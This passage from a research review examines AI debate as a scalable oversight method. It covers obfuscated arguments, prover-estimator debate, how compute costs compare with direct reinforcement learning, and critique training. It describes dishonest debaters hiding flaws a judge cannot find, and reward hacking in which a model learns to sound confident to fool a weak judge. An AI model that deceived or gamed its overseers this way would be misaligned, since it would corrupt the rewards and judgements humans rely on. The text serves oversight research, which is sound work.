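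*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on debates between people, describes the same problem in human experts. In a debate, experts must either justify their instincts to a layperson or make the whole argument without relying on them. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could, in a reasonable time, write down an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify.

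The ratio can also favour debate. When the answerer has to produce a solution, such as a plan or timetable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the solution as given and count only the work of arguing that it is correct. A timetable that satisfies 10,000 constraints may take a very long search to find, but checking it takes only about 10,000 steps, so debate adds almost no computation to what answering already requires. Debate takes much more computation than answering when a model can see the answer quickly but the shortest argument that people can follow is long. If no such argument of manageable length exists, the theorem doesn't apply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may do computations of this kind, and leave them as an open problem.

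When a developer needs this much computation depends on how the model is used. Under the 2018 plan, the debate ends with training, and users get the opening answer without the transcript. A model could then keep using its shortcut, as long as it had managed to defend such answers during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, however, plan to run the debate whenever someone uses the model, with no human involved, and to trust the answer if the critic finds no flaw. Every question then requires T log T computation.

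### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The answerer would need much less computation if it did not have to write out the whole argument. It could break its claim into a few subclaims, the critic could dispute one of them, and the answerer could then break that one down. If each claim is split into ten subclaims, down through six levels, the full argument has a million parts at the lowest level, but the players would discuss only about 60 subclaims.

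Barnes and Christiano tested recursive debates like this with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater can exploit them by building a long argument in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the argument fails. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a number of 2,048 bits that is the product of two large primes. A standard primality test quickly shows that it is not prime. The dishonest player claims that it is prime and offers two subclaims:

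1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

(X is a number of suitable size, and factors here exclude the number itself.) At least one subclaim must be false. With a small number such as 8,051, the honest player could find the factor 83 by trial division and point to the false subclaim. With RSA-2048, reliably choosing the false subclaim at each level would amount to factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The honest player needed almost no computation to find the right answer, but defending it would take more computation than anyone has.

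The honest player can instead present a proof that the primality test is reliable. But the dishonest player can then reply that this proof must also contain an error, while claiming not to know where. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number.

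Their physics examples are harder to dismiss. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. The honest arguments they wrote for comparison had around 30 claims each, with less than half of each argument expanded. On the lowest-level claims, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, with the honest player close to 100% confident and the dishonest player at 96%. A judge who looks at one claim can hardly tell these confidence levels apart. Yet if 30 independent claims are each 96% likely to be true, there is only a 29% chance that all of them are.

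They conclude that if the honest player has limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions we could have verified with that much power anyway. Limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the set of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class where one side provides a complete proof and a checker with access to random numbers verifies it in polynomial time. The debaters could then write out their proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human look for errors.

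The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation by making the answerer do almost exactly that. With the whole transcript available, a critic can find any wrong step in about T log T operations. Under these rules, a programmer defending a large code change would have to document how and why every part works before the reviewer asked any questions.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep recursion without requiring the critic to find the flaw. The answerer, called the prover, still splits its claim into q subclaims. An estimator replaces the critic and only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The prover and estimator repeat this for d rounds, and a human judgement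 settles the matter in the final round. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the direction of the error correctly.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives a joint probability for every combination of answers, so it can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still assign zero probability to all ten being true. When the prover picks a subclaim, it will probably be true, and the estimator will be off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover gains very little. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The estimator now only needs to express its uncertainty about where the factor is, instead of factoring the number.

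A dishonest estimator can use the same strategy against an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can still insist that one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. The honest prover can again gain only a little by picking one. This case looks the same as the one with an honest estimator, so the protocol cannot reward the honest estimator without also rewarding the dishonest one.

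This is why the guarantee for honest provers needs a stability assumption. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims and M the rule that combines them into a verdict on the main claim. The argument is ρ-stable if, whenever we replace z with random answers z′ that are each wrong with probability at most ε,

$$\Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, making one of them false at random gives each only a 10% chance of being wrong but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ must be at least 10. The paper contrasts this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 200 out of 300 studies do, a sceptic has to overturn 50 of those 200, a quarter, to remove the majority. That argument has ρ = 4 for any number of studies in the same proportion. Many mathematical proofs are fragile, like the first argument, while conclusions from plentiful noisy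 evidence tend to be stable.

The theorem has one part for each player. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim in a stable argument has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator. Conversely, for any prover strategy there is a fairly small estimator that holds the prover's expected reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

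where η is an error that a larger estimator can reduce. Apart from η, a prover that is right 90% of the time gets at most 90% of what an honest one is guaranteed. The upper limit doesn't depend on stability, so unstable arguments do not let a dishonest prover win. The cost falls on honest provers whose only workable argument is unstable. They can lose with a correct answer, and training then steers the model away from an answer that an answer key would have rewarded.

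These rules require much less computation from the answerer than writing out a transcript. It has to judge roughly q subclaims in each of d rounds, so ten subclaims per round over six rounds require about 60 judgements instead of a million. But it has to be able to answer whichever subclaims come up, so an unexplained short cut to the main answer is still not enough.

Most of the computation moves to the estimator, whose size in the theorem is O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²). With q = 10 subclaims per claim, 2^(3q) is about a billion. The error η also has to be smaller than the reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), so the estimator's size grows roughly as ρ^(2d), while the full argument has about q^d parts. By this arithmetic, a very deep debate saves computation only if ρ is below the square root of q. In the drug example, where ρ = 4, saving computation would require more than 16 subclaims per claim, and 2^(3q) would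 exceed 10^14. These are upper bounds, and a trained network might need far less computation.

The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find the estimator. It shows that a small one exists by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this construction, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 revision corrects this.

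If arguments have to be robust to errors anyway, a second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design proofs that let a single model convince the judge, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgements changed. In their most efficient version for such robust computations, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements, and the guarantee holds against any dishonest prover limited to polynomial time. A model trained this way would not have to learn a critic's role. But the prover has to apply cryptographic techniques to a precisely specified computation, which is very different from arguing in ordinary language. The paper also cites a proof that no such method can work for all computations that depend on outside judgements.

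### Training small models as prover and estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether real language models can learn the prover-estimator game. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended one answer, and stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Both players started as the same model but had separate weights, so learning one role could not interfere with the other.

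Training improved almost nothing. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator wavered around 60%, compared with the 50% that guessing would score if true and false subclaims were equally common. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved hardly any differently from the untrained model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% for nearly everything, although it was given the passage. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for four days with no clear gain.

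Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions fail when models learn by gradient descent, and that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale". Their data don't support a conclusion that firm, and they list model size, limited computing power and shallow debates among the study's limitations.

The prover's poor results more likely came from the training method than from a shortage of capacity. Guan and Hou updated the prover only once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations in the main runs, so it had no more than 20 updates. After so few updates the network had barely changed, so it can't have reached the limit of what it could learn. The reward was also noisy, because the commercial models often had to judge subclaims that made little sense. The larger models did no better, which is weak evidence against a shortage of capacity.

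The estimator's failure is harder to explain, because it was updated at every iteration and learned directly from labelled subclaims, which are a far richer signal than a debate reward. Small models may be too weak at reading long passages to judge such claims, which would be a limit of capacity or prior training. Incoherent subclaims or unreliable labels could produce the same result.

The experiment also did not measure how debate affects the ability to answer questions. Guan and Hou describe a comparison model that answers directly, but they report no results for it, so we don't know whether the provers could answer the questions. If they could not, the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The study did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

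Guan and Hou propose training the estimator alone on a fixed set of coherent subclaims before letting the two players compete. Training all three model sizes this way, until each stopped improving, would help show whether the estimator fails for lack of capacity. If the small estimator levelled off well below the large one, lack of capacity would be a plausible explanation. If all three learned the task and failed only once the prover began to adapt, the problem would lie in how the game is trained.

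## What training for the answer directly also requires

Irving and colleagues' first reply to the capacity worry is that training a model directly for the answer is "often impossible" without an auxiliary network. Developers discard such networks after training, and debate's critic would be another. Their 2018 paper gives the examples of the value network in reinforcement learning and the module that generates questions in a method called amplification. Many developers of language models have since stopped using value networks, so the reply needs checking against current training methods.

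### Why reinforcement learning uses a baseline

In a policy gradient method, the model attempts many questions, and each attempt shifts its weights a little. The average shift is

$$g=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b(q))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)\big].$$

Here q is the question, a is the model's answer, and π_θ(a|q) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer. Moving the weights along the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(a|q) makes the answer more likely. R is the reward for the attempt, the baseline b(q) is a number that may depend on the question but not on the answer, and 𝔼 is the average over questions and attempts. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

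Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average shift. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the baseline's contribution is

$$b(q)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q)=b(q)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid q)=b(q)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

What it changes is the noise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a baseline, the weight on an update is 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 otherwise, so the mean squared weight is 0.9. With a baseline of 0.9, right answers get a weight of 0.1 and wrong answers get −0.9. The mean squared weight is then

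$$0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09.$$

If right and wrong answers have gradients of similar size, the baseline makes the updates roughly ten times less noisy. Without it, the model would need about ten times as many attempts to get equally reliable updates. The benefit is much smaller on hard questions. For a model that is right with probability p, a perfect baseline reduces the mean squared weight from p to p(1 − p), which at 10% accuracy is only a drop from 0.1 to 0.09.

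Nobody knows in advance how often the model will get a given question right, so developers train a value network to predict it. After each attempt, they adjust this network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that the model received. (Reinforcement learning researchers call a value network a "critic", which explains some of the paper titles below. It has nothing to do with the critic in debate.)

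A value network for a language model usually makes a new prediction after every token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step. If the predicted chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.3 during one step of a proof, training can blame that step and spare the sound ones before it. The standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates how much better or worse than expected each token was by

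$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where s_t is the text before token t and V is the network's prediction. At the last token, the actual reward replaces V(s_{t+1}). When λ is 1, the sum reduces to R − V(s_t), an ordinary baseline. A smaller λ relies more on predictions and less on the actual result, which reduces noise but lets the network's mistakes distort the updates. As Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, point out, with λ = 0.95 the final reward has almost no influence on a token 100 places earlier, because 0.95^100 is about 0.006.

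The value network affects only the size and sign of the updates, so developers can delete it after training without changing the model's answers. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) takes advantage of this by giving the value network the reference answer, which the model never receives. In a test with 1,460 math problems, this made training faster, but accuracy on new competition problems also started to decline sooner.

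### Amplification's question generator

Amplification, which Christiano and others proposed in 2018, trains a model on questions that people can't answer unaided. A person splits a question into subquestions, the model answers those, and the person combines the results. For example, if the question is whether a firm can afford a new factory, the person might ask the model what the factory costs and how much the firm can borrow. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it better at answering subquestions in the next round.

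Because human time is expensive, amplification also trains networks to do the person's share of the work. In the version Irving and colleagues describe, an answerer gives answers, a questioner generates subquestions, and a checker combines the sub-answers. All three learn by imitating examples, but users need only the answerer.

Amplification's questioner is more like a debate critic than a value network is, since it has to write sensibly about the problem. But amplification is also a proposal for keeping advanced AI under human control, and a developer who wanted only the strongest model wouldn't have to use it. Its questioner therefore can't show that debate's less safe rivals have similar overhead, so that part of the reply depends on value networks.

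### How far the critic resembles a value network

A value network reads existing text and outputs numbers, but a debate critic has to write an argument, and generating text takes up much of the computation in reinforcement learning. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on command-line tasks, and generating text took about 80% of the estimated computing time in their runs without a value network. In debate, the critic generates more text for every answer it reviews, and the judge then has to read both the answer and the critique.

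Predicting one number can still be hard. To estimate the chance of success at each step of a solution, a value network has to detect where the solution goes wrong, which is also much of a debate critic's job. Value networks often fail at this. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that they can tell responses apart but don't track how the chance of success changes within a single response.

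The more serious difference is that a bad critic changes the judge's verdict, and therefore the reward R. If the critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, training will move the model away from correct answers however many attempts it makes. A bad baseline makes the updates noisier but, by the equation above, doesn't change their average direction. The exception is a value network used with λ below 1, which can bias the updates, though developers can reduce this bias by raising λ.

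Debate training also needs a baseline, because the updates to both the answerer and the critic are noisy. Developers need the critic in addition to everything they would have used to steady direct training.

Capacity is a concern mainly if these networks share weights with the model that answers. A value network for a language model is typically a second full-sized model, which doubles the memory needed, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), but uses none of the answering model's capacity. Debaters usually share one set of weights, as they did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, so learning to criticise could interfere with learning to answer.

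Developers can reverse either arrangement. *SPO++* (2026) names one recent method, SAO, that keeps the value network separate and another, SAPO, that shares weights between the value estimate and the policy. If debaters also had separate weights, the analogy would be much closer, but they would then not compete for capacity, which is the problem the reply was meant to excuse.

### Training without a value network

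A simpler way to find a baseline is to ask the model the same question several times and average the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which appeared in 2024, does this. If the model gives G answers with rewards R_1 to R_G, whose mean is μ and standard deviation σ, every token in answer i gets the weight

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose six of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about 0.58 and each wrong answer about −1.73. The method uses no auxiliary network. But the model learns nothing from a question when all eight answers are right or all are wrong, and the good steps in a wrong answer get the same negative weight as the bad ones.

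GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, and according to Wei and colleagues, most open-source developers then abandoned value networks. This is evidence against the claim that direct training often requires an auxiliary network. Value networks might still produce better models, and several teams have tested this since 2025.

Yue and colleagues at ByteDance made a strong case for value networks. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students. Their method, which uses a value network, scored 60. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, scored 50, and DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model of the same size scored 47. But ordinary PPO, which also uses a value network, scored only 5, because the network's predictions went wrong and the model stopped reasoning before it answered. Yue and colleagues'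 own method scored 11 when they skipped training the value network before the policy started to learn.

The value network accounts for only part of the 10-point lead over DAPO. The ByteDance method also gives the model 16 attempts at each question and adds a term that trains it to imitate its own correct answers. Removing the repeated attempts lowered the score by 5 points, and removing the imitation term lowered it by 6.

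Qi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the same policy update rule and the same total number of attempts for both kinds of baseline. In models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, the value network matched or beat the group average using only one attempt per question instead of 16. They first had to stop it from predicting impossible values. When rewards could only be 0 or 1, a standard value network sometimes predicted values outside that range, which made training unstable.

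Value networks seem especially useful for agents, models that work through many steps with tools. Some tasks take an agent far longer than others, and with GRPO the finished attempts must wait for the slowest one in their group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one attempt per task and a separate value network, updated twice as often as the policy. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, this method (the SAO mentioned above) scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for a stabilised version of GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, where the models could run Python code, SAO scored 97.3% and the stabilised GRPO 93.5%. SAO was also used to help train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

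This result depended on first training the value network on a large amount of data. *Li2SAO* (2026) describes a lighter reproduction without that pretrained network, which only the original team has. In that reproduction, GRPO did better on single-response reasoning tasks, but using a value network still did better on tasks with many steps.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the best choice depends on how many attempts go into each update. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They approximate how well an update points in the right direction by

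$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where B is the number of attempts per update, ν measures the noise, and c is how well the update would point with unlimited attempts. A value network tends to lower ν, which helps when B is small. Its prediction errors can also lower c, and more attempts can't repair that. On a simulated running task with 200 steps, GRPO's ν was about 4,000. By the formula, an update from 1,024 attempts is then only 45% as well aimed as it could be, while one from 65,536 attempts reaches 97%.

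The language models followed the same pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but with 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On the command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, but with 2,048 the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. A value network can also save money. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update did as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours on an H100 chip instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO was 18 to 29% cheaper. Wei and colleagues used only one starting model for each type of task, and one training run per setting on the command line, so the exact crossover points may not hold elsewhere.

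The first reply therefore holds only in a weaker form. Direct training doesn't need an auxiliary network, but developers still train one as large as the model when they think the benefit will justify the compute, and then discard it. Training a critic for debate and discarding it would therefore not be an unusual use of compute. Debate might benefit more from a value network than direct training does, because each attempt also requires a critique and a verdict, and the extra compute makes it more worthwhile to learn more from each attempt. None of this shows that a network that has to learn both roles will answer as well as one that learns only to answer.

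### What a reward costs

Both a value network and a group average need rewards to work with. The four main sources have different costs:

| Source of reward | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Someone has to write each answer, but checking is almost free | Checks only the final answer, and many tasks have no key |
| Human judge | A person's time for every verdict | People miss errors in work they can't fully follow |
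| Learned reward model | Human verdicts to train it, then a little computation | The trained model can exploit its errors |
| Model judge | Computation for every verdict | The same, and the judge may be too weak to check the work |

Training directly on answers may require an answer key for fewer problems than one would expect. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen mathematics model on eight problems. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 30 points before its training reward levelled off. At that stage, a run with 2,048 problems was doing no better on average. The model had probably learned most of the mathematics beforehand, since Llama models, which had less mathematical pretraining, needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully.

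The same study also tested training on answer keys that contained mistakes. The Qwen models could still learn mathematics and science. A Llama model trained on mathematics did worse once at least half of the answers in the key were wrong. Its training reward still rose almost as usual, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers.

An answer key also doesn't check how the model arrived at its answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose to test debate on programming and logic puzzles. In an accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they explain that they had found mathematics problems with only a final answer unsuitable. Even on recent olympiad problems, models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, so exposing a bad step did not show that the answer was wrong.

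People can't grade most of the answers in this training. The largest mathematics runs by Wei and colleagues made 800 updates with 4,096 attempts per update, or nearly 3.3 million graded answers. At five minutes per answer, human grading would take about 270,000 hours, more than 130 years of full-time work for one person. People also can't grade as fast as the model changes. Elasky and colleagues note that developers usually collect human labels in advance, so the labels increasingly describe answers that the model no longer gives.

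This is why Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that debate may not keep up with training in simulated environments, and why they proposed letting a learned judge decide most debates. They argued that this judge could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers could test the judge by giving people some of the same debates and comparing the verdicts.

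The concession still holds for tasks that a program can check, where debate has little to offer. The command-line agents, for example, worked in a simulated computer, and hidden tests graded the result without a human or AI judge. For work that no program can check, direct training also needs a judge, so the cost of human input affects both methods. Debate still gives the judge more to read, and the extra reading is worthwhile only if the verdicts improve.

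Learned judges solve the problem of cost by accepting more errors. The model judge that Kenton and colleagues used was able to solve only about two thirds of the problems itself, and the models it judged soon became better at them than it was. How much a judge's errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, regardless of how the model writes them. The average reward for being right then exceeds the average reward for being wrong by

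$$t-f.$$

An answer key accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so the difference between the two acceptance rates is 1. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones reduces that difference to 0.5. Training would become slower and noisier, but it would still favour right answers. If the judge instead always accepts wrong answers that sound confident, the model can learn to sound confident. The judge would then accept a growing share of its wrong answers, and the difference may disappear. This is reward hacking, and extra attempts only give the model more opportunities to discover that sounding confident is rewarded.

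### When a critic improves a weak judge's labels

A critic might correct a mistaken reward, which a value network can't do, and Elasky and colleagues measured how often this happens. A stronger model answered a question, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In debate, before the judge decided, a second copy of the stronger model read the answer and argued that it was right or wrong, whichever it believed. In consultancy, only the answerer argued. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known solutions that the researchers could check the judge against.

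The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers combines the share of the judge's "right" labels that are correct with the share of right answers that the judge labels "right". The F1 score for wrong answers is calculated the same way. Macro-F1 penalises judges who approve every answer. If 70% of the answers are right, such a judge is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

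The five pairs used models from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Opus) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the claims itself.

| Answerer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
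| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no clear difference to the other two. In all five, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this ability alone didn't make it a useful critic. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate didn't clearly help, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said.

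One programming problem shows how a good objection helps a judge. The task was to construct a tree (a branching diagram) of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The answerer's program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and pointed out that the program fails when n = 3 and s = 3, where no such tree exists because the sizes add up to at least 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program without needing to know how to solve the problem.

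In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, overruled the critic on the false grounds that the program handled this case separately.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. Elasky and colleagues consider this more valuable than reducing wrongful rejections, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. But when training uses a baseline b, an unrewarded answer gets a weight of −b and becomes less likely, so rejecting a right answer also does some harm. On hard tasks, where the judge accepts 20% of answers, b is about 0.2, so an accepted wrong answer has a weight of about 0.8 and a rejected right answer about −0.2. On easy tasks, where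 the judge accepts 90%, the weights are about 0.1 and −0.9, so wrongly rejecting an answer does more harm than wrongly accepting one.

The critic also needed only one turn. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the labels, so this form of help takes fairly little work.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the results depended partly on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the labels, and their critics had no debate training either. If an ordinary model with different instructions were a good enough critic, the answerer would never have to share its weights with a critic in training. But a frozen critic brought no benefit in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. A fixed critic may catch a model's current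 mistakes but miss those the model learns to make when rewarded for getting past that critic.

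## Whether practice at criticism improves answers

Learning to criticise may not reduce a model's ability to answer questions. In their second reply to the capacity worry, Irving and colleagues said that arguing against oneself is a good way to think. If so, a model needs much of the same skill to answer well, and debate training might even make it more capable.

This argument contains two claims. The first is that criticism helps while a model is working on a question, because it can draft an answer, look for objections and revise. The second is that a model with practice in criticism gives better answers on its own, when nobody objects. Only the second claim bears on the capacity worry.

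Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to write critiques and found that the models became much better at solving math problems. But when a model critiqued and revised its own solutions before answering, it consistently did worse than when it answered directly. It missed errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong.

### One network that solves and checks

The 2026 debate experiments did not compare answer-key training with and without extra practice as a critic, but Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, made a similar comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,523 math problems. Each round of training had five steps:

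1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems.
2. A program compares the final answers with the answer key. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −0.5. An answer outside the required box scores −1.
3. The model gets 128 of its own solutions back, along with the scoring rules. It writes eight critiques of each, ending every critique with a predicted score.
4. The program rewards a critique if the predicted score matches the real one.
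5. The solutions and critiques together update the same weights.

The comparison models had the same settings but only solved problems. The critic's practice was therefore added to the answering practice without replacing any of it. The table shows average percent accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to solve and check | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to solve and check |
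|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

This looks more like no change than the consistent improvement in solving that Liu and colleagues describe. Most of the gain comes from one test, the AMC 2023 competition, which has only 40 questions. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 5 points there, the equivalent of two questions. On the other four tests, the average gain was less than 0.1 points for the two smaller models and about 0.3 points for the largest.

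If checking took capacity away from solving, the smallest network should have suffered most. Its average didn't fall, which is some evidence against this, although it did lose 0.7 points on one test, MATH500. When the researchers increased the number of critiques until there were as many as solutions, accuracy at solving went up, dipped slightly and went up again, while checking kept improving.

However, the models may not have learned much about criticism. The smallest one solved 2.9% of the problems from AIME 2024 and scored 85% at checking its own solutions, but calling every solution wrong would have scored up to 97%. On Minerva Math, another test, the largest model solved 34.6% of the problems and scored 48.6% at checking, when calling every solution wrong would have scored up to 65%. A network that has learned only a little about checking has not had to use much of its capacity for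 it. Rewards for both tasks also rose throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show where the models would have levelled off.

There are some signs that checking carried over into solving. One problem asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The 7-billion-parameter model that had only practised solving answered 222, and tried to verify this by showing that 222 is divisible by 2 and 3. The model that had also practised checking answered 2220 and confirmed that it ends in 0, as every multiple of 30 must. Among solutions containing words such as "verify" or "recheck", this model's accuracy was 6.5 points higher. But the share of solutions containing such words rose by only about one percentage point, so this can't have raised overall accuracy by much.

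In another variant, models practised on a fixed set of solutions written by a fully trained model, instead of on their own latest solutions. They ended up much worse at checking but about equally good at solving, which suggests that the two skills are only weakly linked.

The critic in this experiment also had an easier job than a critic in debate, because it only had to be right about a solution, not convince a judge. The near-zero loss of capability therefore applies to honest checking, and training for persuasion could cause a larger loss.

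### Learning from a stronger model's critiques

The gains in *Critique Fine-Tuning* are much larger, but they come from a different kind of training. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions, mostly on mathematics, with unreliable solutions and had GPT-4o write a critique of each solution. They then trained weaker models, with 7 billion parameters, to reproduce the critiques, without any reward or competition between models. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate solutions.

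| Model | Untrained | Best result from imitating solutions | Imitating critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

These are average scores on six mathematics tests, which the models answered directly, without writing critiques. Longer training texts do not explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when the critiques were about as short as ordinary solutions. On five of the tests it averaged 50.2, close to the 50.9 of a model trained from the same starting point by reinforcement learning. Training on critiques took 8 hours of H100 time, compared with 1,152 for reinforcement learning, but this excludes the computation GPT-4o used to write the critiques.

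These results show that learning to criticise can make a model considerably better at solving problems, even when some of the critiques it learns from are wrong (about 20% of a sample of 50 contained errors). But GPT-4o wrote those critiques, and each may point out where a solution goes wrong, explain why and suggest a better approach, so it can contain more mathematics than a correct solution does. In debate, the critic has no stronger model's critiques to imitate and has to discover good objections from wins and losses, which carry far less information.

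Learning to criticise didn't make Qwen2.5-Math-7B a worse solver in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. The model scored 49.7 after training on 50,000 worked solutions from another dataset, and 54.8 after training on both those solutions and critiques, though some of that increase may come from having twice as many examples. Training on the critiques alone gave 57.1, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training conflict. But the capacity worry is about what happens to an answerer that also learns to criticise, so the relevant baseline is the model trained only on worked solutions.

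### Models that discuss their answers

Much research uses "multi-agent debate" to mean a largely cooperative process in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. There is no winner and usually no judge.

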